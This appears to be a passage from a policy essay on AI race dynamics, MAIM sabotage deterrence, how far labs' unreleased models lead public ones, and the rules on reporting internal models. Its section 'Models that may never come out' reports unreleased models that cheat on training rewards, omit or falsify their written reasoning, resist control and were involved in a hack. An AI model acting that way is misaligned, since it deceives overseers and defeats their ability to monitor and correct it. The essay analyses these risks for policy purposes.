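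Kokotajlo's point about spies is more convincing for China than for American competitors, which have no intelligence service. Published internal test scores would give those American companies the same kind of hint that o1 gave DeepSeek, and would help them raise money for the research. That would reduce safety if the front runner would otherwise have spent its lead on safety work, but keeping competitors ignorant wouldn't make anyone safer if the front runner would have pressed on regardless.

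### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this argument mathematically and found that knowing more about the competition can make a disaster more likely. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

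A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team's AI works, the first team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model assumes a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two teams are bitter enemies, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Each team gains only if it wins and its AI works, so its expected payoff is *s* multiplied by its chance of winning.

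Suppose neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take every precaution, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 55 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would fall to roughly 0.9 × 0.549 = 0.494. Neither team gains by reducing safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rival's. In equilibrium each chooses *s* = *x*/2. To see why, imagine that the rival follows this rule. Its score is then half its capability, which could with equal likelihood be anything from 0 to 1. A team with a score of *x* − *s* therefore wins with probability *x* − *s*, and expects

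*s* × (*x* − *s*),

which is largest when *s* = *x*/2. Strong teams can afford to be careful and weak teams gamble. Since the stronger team always wins under this rule, a very reckless winner emerges only when both teams are weak. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk of disaster is one third.

Finally, suppose that both teams know both capabilities, and that the leader has 1.5 and its rival 1.3. The rival gets nothing if the leader wins, so it will drop every precaution if that gives it any chance. With no precautions it would score 1.3. To stay ahead, the leader has to score at least as much, so its safety can't exceed 0.2, and its AI causes a disaster 80 percent of the time. More generally, the leader's safety equals its lead, Δ, divided by *e*, up to the maximum of 1. If the rival's capability were only 0.4, the leader could take every precaution and still win. To get the average,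 one weights the risk at each lead, 1 − Δ, by how often that lead occurs:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12, or about 42 percent.

| What each team knows | Average risk of disaster | Leader 1.5, rival 1.3 | Leader 1.5, rival 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 80% | 0% |

A leader who knows the rival's capability takes fewer risks when far ahead and more when only just ahead. On average this knowledge increases the danger here, because two teams are more often close together than both weak. The increase is larger when skill counts for more. With *µ* = 4, the risk is about 8 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 23 percent if each also knows the other's.

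Whether secrecy is more dangerous depends on how much the teams dislike each other and how much skill matters. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (*µ*) at 1, the risk of disaster is 42 percent when every team has full knowledge and 56 percent when each knows only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues favour sharing information when enmity is low and skill matters little, and keeping it secret otherwise. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

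The model doesn't quite describe a superintelligence built in secret. A developer with such a system would know its own strength, which rules out the model's safest case, where no developer knows its own strength or anyone else's. It would also see its rivals' products while they couldn't see its best system, and the model has no case with such one-sided information. A developer who was secretly far ahead could take every precaution and still finish first. But it would have to estimate its lead correctly, and its competitors might also be hiding their progress.

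### When knowing more makes the race safer

In the 2013 model the higher score always wins, so even a tiny advantage can be worth a big risk. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 percent when *m* is 6, and almost always when *m* is 50.

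At low decisiveness, cutting corners gains a state very little, and two evenly matched states that can see each other soon go back to being careful. States that can't see each other change their behaviour less. They also never learn when the other side is too far ahead or behind to be worth racing. In the paper's main example, with enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, secrecy is more dangerous than openness when *m* is below 6, and less dangerous when *m* is above 6.

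Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with real technology races. In October 1957, Sputnik showed the American public that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States sped up and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Uncertainty about a rival can also start a race, as when the United States built missiles in large numbers to close a gap that didn't exist. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to fit their theory, and some have other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for example, had no means of joining a nuclear race.

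The history of the atomic bomb suggests that the value of extra effort can change during a project. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell whether extra effort would be worthwhile, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission in open journals. By 1942, American and British scientists knew roughly what they had to do, and publication had largely stopped. Spending then rose sharply.

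The danger of openness depends on how AI progresses. If a rapid intelligence explosion is possible and developers know how to start one, a lead of a few weeks could decide the race, and two evenly matched developers would be safer not knowing how close they were. If progress is slower and depends on adoption by factories, armies and hospitals, a small lead matters little and disclosure makes the race safer. So people who most fear a secret superintelligence because they expect a fast explosion also have the most reason to fear disclosure between close rivals.

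Later work suggests that a team far behind won't always give up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap makes a disaster more likely, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of the results. People seem to behave in a similar way. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in a game of at least five rounds, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. With a public leaderboard, every team except the leader would know it was behind.

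Governments might also decide not to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers a choice between a completely safe pause and a race with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. It finds that self-interest alone could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. Uncertainty about how to build a superintelligence makes agreement easier, because a front runner who is sure of winning has more reason to race. That would be an argument for publishing the risks of superintelligence while keeping the methods for building it secret.

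### Deterrence by sabotage

A pause would be easier to keep if each side could punish the other for breaking it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another from trying to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt. A government would have less reason to start a project if it expected to lose it before finishing. Each state would watch its rivals' AI projects for signs that one was approaching a dangerous stage. Their main example of such a stage is an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A state that saw these signs would begin with covert sabotage. If that failed, it would move on to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI.

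The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side can still destroy the other after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before the rival has done any harm. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think AI projects are easy targets for now, because the data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground, the supply of advanced chips has weak points, and security at most developers is lax.

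Deterrence does not work against a project that nobody can see. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would mostly be counting chips and data centres, which may be a poor measure of how close a rival is to superintelligence. A better algorithm could matter more, and it would not show up in satellite photographs. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for an intelligence service to follow, and be spread across a dozen or more companies with many sites each. Rivals will also try to mislead the intelligence services watching them.

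A state could then miss a real project or attack a harmless one. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is about to build a superintelligence and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. China retaliates, and the crisis escalates. The high stakes make mistaken attacks more likely. If a government thinks missing a real project would be fifty times as bad as attacking a harmless one, then by this arithmetic it should attack whenever it puts the chance of a real project above about 2 percent. Of the attacks ordered at that threshold, 49 in every 50 would hit something harmless. If each side knows the other reasons this way, each has a motive to strike first.

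Critics have also attacked the idea of a clear red line. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney note that everyone can tell when a nuclear attack has happened, whereas AI research is automated gradually. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis argues that a country could automate a little more of its research each month without any single step seeming to justify an attack. By the time the research was fully automated, a superintelligence might be too close to stop. Moving the line earlier doesn't help much, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is usually good at the programming that AI research requires.

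Abecassis also finds the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. But the threat is supposed to apply when a rival crosses the line, and without inspections nobody can tell whether it has. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres or targets outside AI, but that would look much more like blackmail.

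It is also unclear whether sabotage would stop a determined state. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to the last good one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly. If sabotage only causes delay, the threat of it may not deter a government that thinks it is competing for control of the world.

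Rendall and colleagues raise the opposite doubt, that states might never carry out the threat. Many politicians still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to picture one nuclear power attacking another over computers that appear to be doing nothing harmful. They think clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could change this.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these complaints are about the race itself, since rivals would spy on each other, panic and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Discussing the limits in advance, agreeing on small first steps and introducing inspections would at least reduce the chance of a blunder. They also deny that a deterrent needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive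 it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Most forecasts they know of give an intelligence recursion months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to act. A state that refused inspections and fortified its data centres would reveal its intentions, and would have to spend money and effort on defence that could have gone into research.

They are right that the temptation to attack would exist anyway, but that doesn't make false alarms any rarer. The proposal also still depends on the forecast that the decisive stage would take months or years. If it took a few weeks, a slow series of warnings would be useless. Vague threats have also worked best against acts that everyone notices, such as a blackout. When the act is hidden, both sides have to guess where the line is and whether anyone has crossed it.

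The case for openness also conflicts with the argument about theft. Foreign governments can now monitor American AI companies because those companies are badly protected. If the companies reached SL5, their weights would be safe, but China could see much less of what they were doing. A spy inside a laboratory can steal a model as easily as report on it, so neither government is likely to tolerate the other's spies for the sake of stability. Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can check those more easily without seeing any secrets, but the world would have to forgo some of the benefits of advanced AI or wait longer for them.

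### What a developer could disclose

Kokotajlo proposes a compromise in which the public learns what the best systems can do, scientists can study them, and terrorists don't get the weights. Once a company's models reached an agreed score, it would have to publish its best internal results. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the company was still using. The company would keep an up-to-date safety case open to public comment, and its employees could criticise it without asking permission. Kokotajlo says he is less sure of these particular measures than of the case against secrecy.

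He admits that disclosure would let some bad actors learn things sooner, but thinks companies and the White House will tend to exaggerate this. A foreign government with good spies probably knows the scores already, and a safety case is of little use for building anything. Giving 10,000 people access is riskier, because some might try to distil the model or get help with biological weapons. The company could limit each person's use and have staff check a sample of the conversations, which would make large-scale copying difficult. But it would also have to vet 10,000 people, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit some of them.

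Another drawback of voluntary disclosure is that careful developers are more likely to volunteer, so their competitors would learn from them and give little back. It would be better for information to pass from reckless developers to careful ones, since a careful developer is more likely to use a lead well. A legal requirement to disclose would be fairer if it were enforced.

Published scores could also give foreign governments some of the visibility that deterrence requires without spying on laboratories. Those governments would still have to decide whether to believe the scores, because a developer could leave out its best model.

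## How far ahead of the public are the labs' unreleased models?

Developers keep their best models out of public view, and they sometimes acknowledge this. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on that month's International Mathematical Olympiad, the top contest for school pupils. GPT-5, released a few weeks later, was a different model. AI Frontiers expected the olympiad model to stay inside the company for months and thought such cases were becoming more common.

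There are two delays between a developer and the public, both starting on the day a model first has an ability. The disclosure delay ends when outsiders hear about the ability, and the release delay ends when the public can use a model that has it. With GPT-4, both delays lasted about seven months. With the olympiad model, outsiders heard within days of the contest but had to wait much longer to use anything as good.

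| Ability | Inside the company by | Outsiders heard | Public could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's general abilities (OpenAI) | August 2022 | March 2023 | March 2023 |
| Olympiad gold standard (OpenAI) | July 2025 | July 2025 | Months later |
| Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills (Anthropic) | April 2026 | April 2026 | Selected organisations only |
| New result on the Riemann zeta function (Anthropic) | August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | Not at the time |
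| Navier–Stokes solution (OpenAI) | Early September 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Unclear |
| Weaknesses in current encryption (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Summer or autumn 2026 | US government: promptly; public: 2 December 2026 | Not yet |
| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Not yet |
| Theoretical attack on newer encryption (Anthropic) | November 2026 | 30 November 2026 | Not yet |
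| Answer to the invariant subspace problem (Anthropic) | Early December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Not yet |

Most of the "inside the company by" dates are the latest possible ones, because the company's announcement is usually the first evidence that its model had the capability. The real delays are therefore longer than the table shows, by an unknown amount.

### Hackers and mathematicians

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't put it on general sale. That month it became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended practice network built by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The institute noted this in a December report on two newer OpenAI models. On 9 November Anthropic released a successor to Mythos Preview. Anyone could buy it as Claude Fable 5.2, which had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology, while organisations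 working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2. The public got a model of this class no more than seven months after the announcement, but with limits on the skills that had worried people.

Most of the other cases come from mathematics, partly because anyone can check a proof without access to the model that found it. OpenAI's September result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to show that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The disclosure delay must have been at least as long as OpenAI took to check and write up the answer.

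An unreleased research version of Claude has made progress on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely connected to the prime numbers. The hypothesis states that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. By August 2026 mathematicians had shown this for at least 41.6 percent of them. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), a staff member asked the model to try the whole problem. It failed, but raised the figure to 67.2 percent. Anthropic did not expect the model's techniques to lead to a full proof.

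On 20 November, 102 days later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof found with Claude. It took up more than 250,000 pages, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, and came with millions of lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. Alpöge had evidently delayed announcing it. He called the timing "horrible" but added, "I just could not live if I waited even longer," as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026).

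Anthropic may have been right about the August techniques, since the later proof could have used others. The proof may also have used a newer model or far more compute. An outsider who read the August post carefully would have had little warning of the proof, even though the company had described its unreleased model openly and, as far as anyone can tell, honestly.

The dates also show that a product launch doesn't close the gap. Alpöge's announcement came eleven days after Fable 5.2 went on sale. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, described the version of Claude behind the proof as still unreleased. On 2 December Anthropic posted another result from an internal model, a five-page answer to the invariant subspace problem. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on a space with infinitely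 many dimensions must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The model found an operator that doesn't, and proof-checking programs confirmed the argument, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

### The encryption findings

In one case the companies told the government but not the public. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that nobody has published a fast way to solve on an ordinary computer, such as recovering two large prime numbers from their product. A big enough quantum computer could solve several of these problems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has issued "post-quantum" standards that rely on different ones. Many organisations were planning to take several years to switch.

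In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began telling the US government that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the federal government. The companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. This account comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published by Axios on 6 December. VandeHei also writes that the administration then asked the companies to pause the work, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal it.

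Accounts of the pause differ. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters article carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three companies had stopped. It reports that Google had brought its cryptography research almost to a standstill in November, and that Anthropic, according to one of the sources, had been waiting since October. VandeHei thought it unclear whether every company had complied. On 8 December, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But in a podcast interview broadcast two days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government had "correctly" decided that it should settle how such sensitive work is done and who sees it. His remark suggests that the government had asked for something.

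The public learned about all this in a single confusing week. Rumours were already circulating that AI was close to settling P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the growing number of warnings that followed.

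In a press release on Wednesday, the NSA (2026) urged operators of national-security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, saying that "Frontier SI companies", meaning AI companies, had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other federal offices denied any "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) pointed out in *Feds* that the NSA's guidance nevertheless told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some widely used to protect websites.

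Neither statement revealed that unreleased models had made the discoveries. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported this on Thursday and the companies confirmed it on Saturday. In their joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics "in recent months" and had promptly told the government. They said they had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, that the post-quantum standards were not affected, and that the public was in no immediate danger. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

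By then bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, had plunged in price, and shares in cybersecurity companies had soared. "People don't need to hoard food," a US official told Caputo and colleagues.

Outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are without seeing them, but there is reason to take them seriously. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the *Financial Times* that the discovery was new and valid. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward the switch of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, an effort they probably wouldn't make just for publicity.

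Nobody seems to have hidden the findings from the American government, but for months banks, software makers and most foreign governments planned their defences without knowing about them. The delay gave adversaries more time to collect encrypted messages, which the NSA's press release warned they are already doing in the hope of reading them later. But announcing the findings early, without a plan for switching encryption methods, would have shown attackers where to look, and would probably have frightened people at least as much.

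Two companies also found the weaknesses independently at about the same time, which supports the view that a lead over close competitors rarely lasts, even when a lead over the public does. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that American restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

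### How many months?

If "summer" means June to August, the public heard about the encryption work three to six months after the first private reports. The delay was seven months for GPT-4 and may have been only days for the olympiad model. It seems to depend more on whether the company wants people to know about a model than on how advanced the model is.

The release delay varies less, though the evidence for it is thin. It was seven months for GPT-4 and an unspecified number of months for the olympiad model. For Mythos Preview it was up to seven months from the announcement, plus however long Anthropic had already been using it. The models that found the encryption weaknesses have probably existed since at least the autumn, and the companies haven't released them. A reasonable estimate is that the public gets an ability three to seven months after the developer does, or later or only in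 a restricted form if the developer considers it dangerous.

That estimate is biased downwards because it can't include cases that are still secret, and the longest delays are counted last. Suppose a company acquires ten abilities on the same day and reveals five after two months and the other five after a year. Somebody counting after six months would find five cases, all with a delay of two months, but the average for all ten is seven months. A list made in mid-November 2026 would have left out the encryption findings.

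The known cases are also unrepresentative. A company gains prestige by announcing a proof and reveals little that competitors can use. It has less reason to announce that a model has become very good at breaking into networks or, above all, at designing its own successor, because that would alarm regulators and help competitors. The table therefore mainly shows what unreleased models can do in a field where developers want to publicize their results. It includes no cases from Chinese companies or government laboratories, but that doesn't mean they have no advanced unreleased models.

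The same problem affects comparisons between countries. One of Reuters' sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Such estimates usually rely on models that outsiders can test. If American companies hold their best models back for five months and Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real gap would be closer to eight months, but it could be almost nothing if Chinese companies hold theirs back for longer.

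### What a month is worth

A gap of five months matters more if models are improving faster. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published some unusually direct evidence about this, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by releasing its record of pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, before the later training that turns it into a product. For each token, the loss is

−ln *p*,

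where *p* is the probability the model had given to the token that actually came next. A model that typically gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a loss of about 1.39. If it improves to one in two, the loss falls to 0.69. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, on which these two models would score 4 and 2. OpenAI tested its models on the company's own code.

Loss normally falls more and more slowly. Under the usual scaling laws it approaches a floor, *E*, as the compute used in training, *C*, increases:

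loss = *E* + *A* / *C*<sup>*α*</sup>,

where *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Take *α* = 0.05 as an illustration, and suppose the loss starts 1.00 above the floor. Ten times as much compute brings it to 0.89 above the floor, and the next two tenfold increases bring it to 0.79 and 0.71. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and achieves less. A developer whose compute grew by the same factor every year would see its progress gradually slow down.

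In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that rate, a developer whose unreleased models are three months ahead of its public products has improved its loss by as much as it would have in 21 months at the earlier pace. OpenAI said that AI could conceivably bring a rapid series of further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

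That doesn't mean the unreleased models are seven times as capable, or that every ability now arrives seven times sooner. Loss on one company's code is a narrow measure, and nobody has a reliable formula for converting it into skill at, say, planning a military campaign. But the acceleration weakens an assumption outsiders have often relied on, that a company's internal model will be about one ordinary product generation better than the one it sells. The difference in ability could grow even if the delay before release stayed the same.

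### Models that may never come out

More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills about unreleased models that were far more powerful than anything on the market and difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to keep future models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

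Their fears are partly about how the models behave. A more capable model finds more ways to earn its training rewards by cheating. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model wrote before answering, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes omit this reasoning or write a misleading version. Mills also reports that unreleased models were responsible for some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

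Anonymous sources are hard to assess. Employees who are worried about safety may be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter, and a rumour that a model is too powerful to sell can help a company's reputation as well as hurt it. But the sources' description of models well ahead of the public ones fits the mathematical results, which outsiders can check. Mills also states that internal models have yet to surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so on this account they are not superintelligent.

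For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. Twenty gave a clear view on what companies would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected companies to keep it internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the government, or expected some mixture. "Internal" generally meant unavailable to customers, not hidden from the government.

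The most common reason for not selling such a model, raised in 12 of the interviews, was that doing so would help competitors. Ten participants mentioned the shortage of compute, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would otherwise cost $1 million in salaries. A company that believed this would have to charge very high prices to make selling access worthwhile.

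The strongest argument against labs holding back their models was commercial pressure, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought researchers underestimated how badly companies need revenue when they have to raise "another $20 billion every year" and show investors that sales are growing. Holding back a good model is expensive if a competitor is selling one. Participants also mentioned leaks, the industry's habit of boasting, and the chance that the government would intervene.

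The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom didn't take part, and found some of the 25 participants through others' recommendations. All 25 spoke before the events of 2026. But the reasons they gave for secrecy have held up well. Compute is still scarce, and the encryption findings have given companies and governments a new reason to restrict what a model can be used for.

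One participant expected a developer to compromise by keeping its best model in-house and selling cheaper models distilled from it, which would satisfy investors. Sales could grow and each new product could be better than the last, even if the best model were never released. Outsiders would then have no release delay to measure and would have to judge the best model by the ones distilled from it.

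## Who has to be told about an unreleased model?

No law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to tell the public that it has built a better model than the one it sells. California and the EU require developers to give a regulator some information about the models they use internally, but the developers decide most of what to report. The US federal government mostly relies on companies to show it their models voluntarily, and it keeps nearly everything about that process secret.

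### California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the imaginary 100-day training run described earlier, at 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would count. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from using their models internally, and a report on each new model when they release it.

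A model that stays inside the company doesn't trigger that public report. Instead, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its own assessments of the risks from internal use. A summary is due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The law doesn't require the summary to name the models or give their test scores. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the law refers to using a model "extensively" inside the company without defining the word, and that the state has no independent way to verify the summaries.

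Developers also have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as an incident. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so if a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best unreleased model, the company might not have to tell the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. By comparison, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

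New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows SB 53, including the quarterly summaries and the undefined term "extensively". But it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires them to register with the state, which will give officials a list of companies to watch. It applies only to models with some connection to New York.

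The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign, sets out one way to comply. The developer of a model headed for the European market must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which may be well before training ends. When the model reaches the market, the developer sends the Commission's AI Office a detailed report. The report must describe how the developer has used the model to build, oversee or test other models, so the office can learn about internal use after it has happened.

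The rules are less clear for a model that never reaches the market. Kwon and Casper think the act probably covers systems that a developer puts into service for its "own use", with a narrow exemption for those built solely for scientific research and development. A model used only for AI research is a strong candidate for that exemption. The act's preamble also suggests excluding models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others. A lawyer could argue either way about a model that designs the company's next product. Even if the act applies, the main document the office receives about an internal model is the company's general safety framework.

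| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Training compute that triggers it | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| Purely internal use | Covered | Covered | Probably covered, except for research |
| Regular report on internal use | Confidential risk summary every three months | Confidential risk summary every three months | None specific to it |
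| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Protects some safety staff | No provision of its own | General EU protection |

### What Congress has proposed

The first federal bill to attempt something similar was the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. Officials could demand a developer's code, training data and weights, and would test for scheming and loss of control. But Kwon and Casper found that the bill's penalties apply only when a developer releases a system. A company could therefore use a scheming model internally for years without breaking the rules.

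In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a broad draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The federal government would take over regulating frontier developers from California, New York and Illinois, where the legislature had just passed a bill. Obernolte's later *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers the development of frontier AI as well as its deployment. A summary from Trahan's office (2026) describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that filed a report 90 days late could be fined up to $90 million. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders against a developer if a catastrophe seemed imminent.

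By September, Senate negotiators had their own draft bill. It would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). But the power to stop a release doesn't help with a model that its owner never meant to release.

None of this had become law by early December 2026. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) judged in late September that Congress was unlikely to act before the midterm elections. On 2 December, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still asking for strict limits. The state laws therefore remain the only American laws that require regular reports on internal models. If a federal law overrode them without requiring such reports, regulators would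 know less than they do now.

### Knowing what to ask for

Kwon and Casper argue that these laws treat AI like an ordinary product, which a company develops and then puts on the market, where it might hurt someone. Internal models don't fit that pattern. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let these models change the company's code or launch training runs. This is riskier than giving customers a chatbot, but the rules for it are weaker.

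The rules are vague about scope, as with California's "extensively" and the EU's research exemption. They also check a model at fixed moments. A model on sale changes in distinct versions because customers need it to stay stable, but engineers can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems at any time. Neither state defines which changes require an updated report before the next quarterly summary. The EU code requires a new assessment after a "material" change, but lets the developer decide what is material. A company that began relying on a new model the day after filing its summary could wait three months before mentioning it, and a fast intelligence explosion might be over by then.

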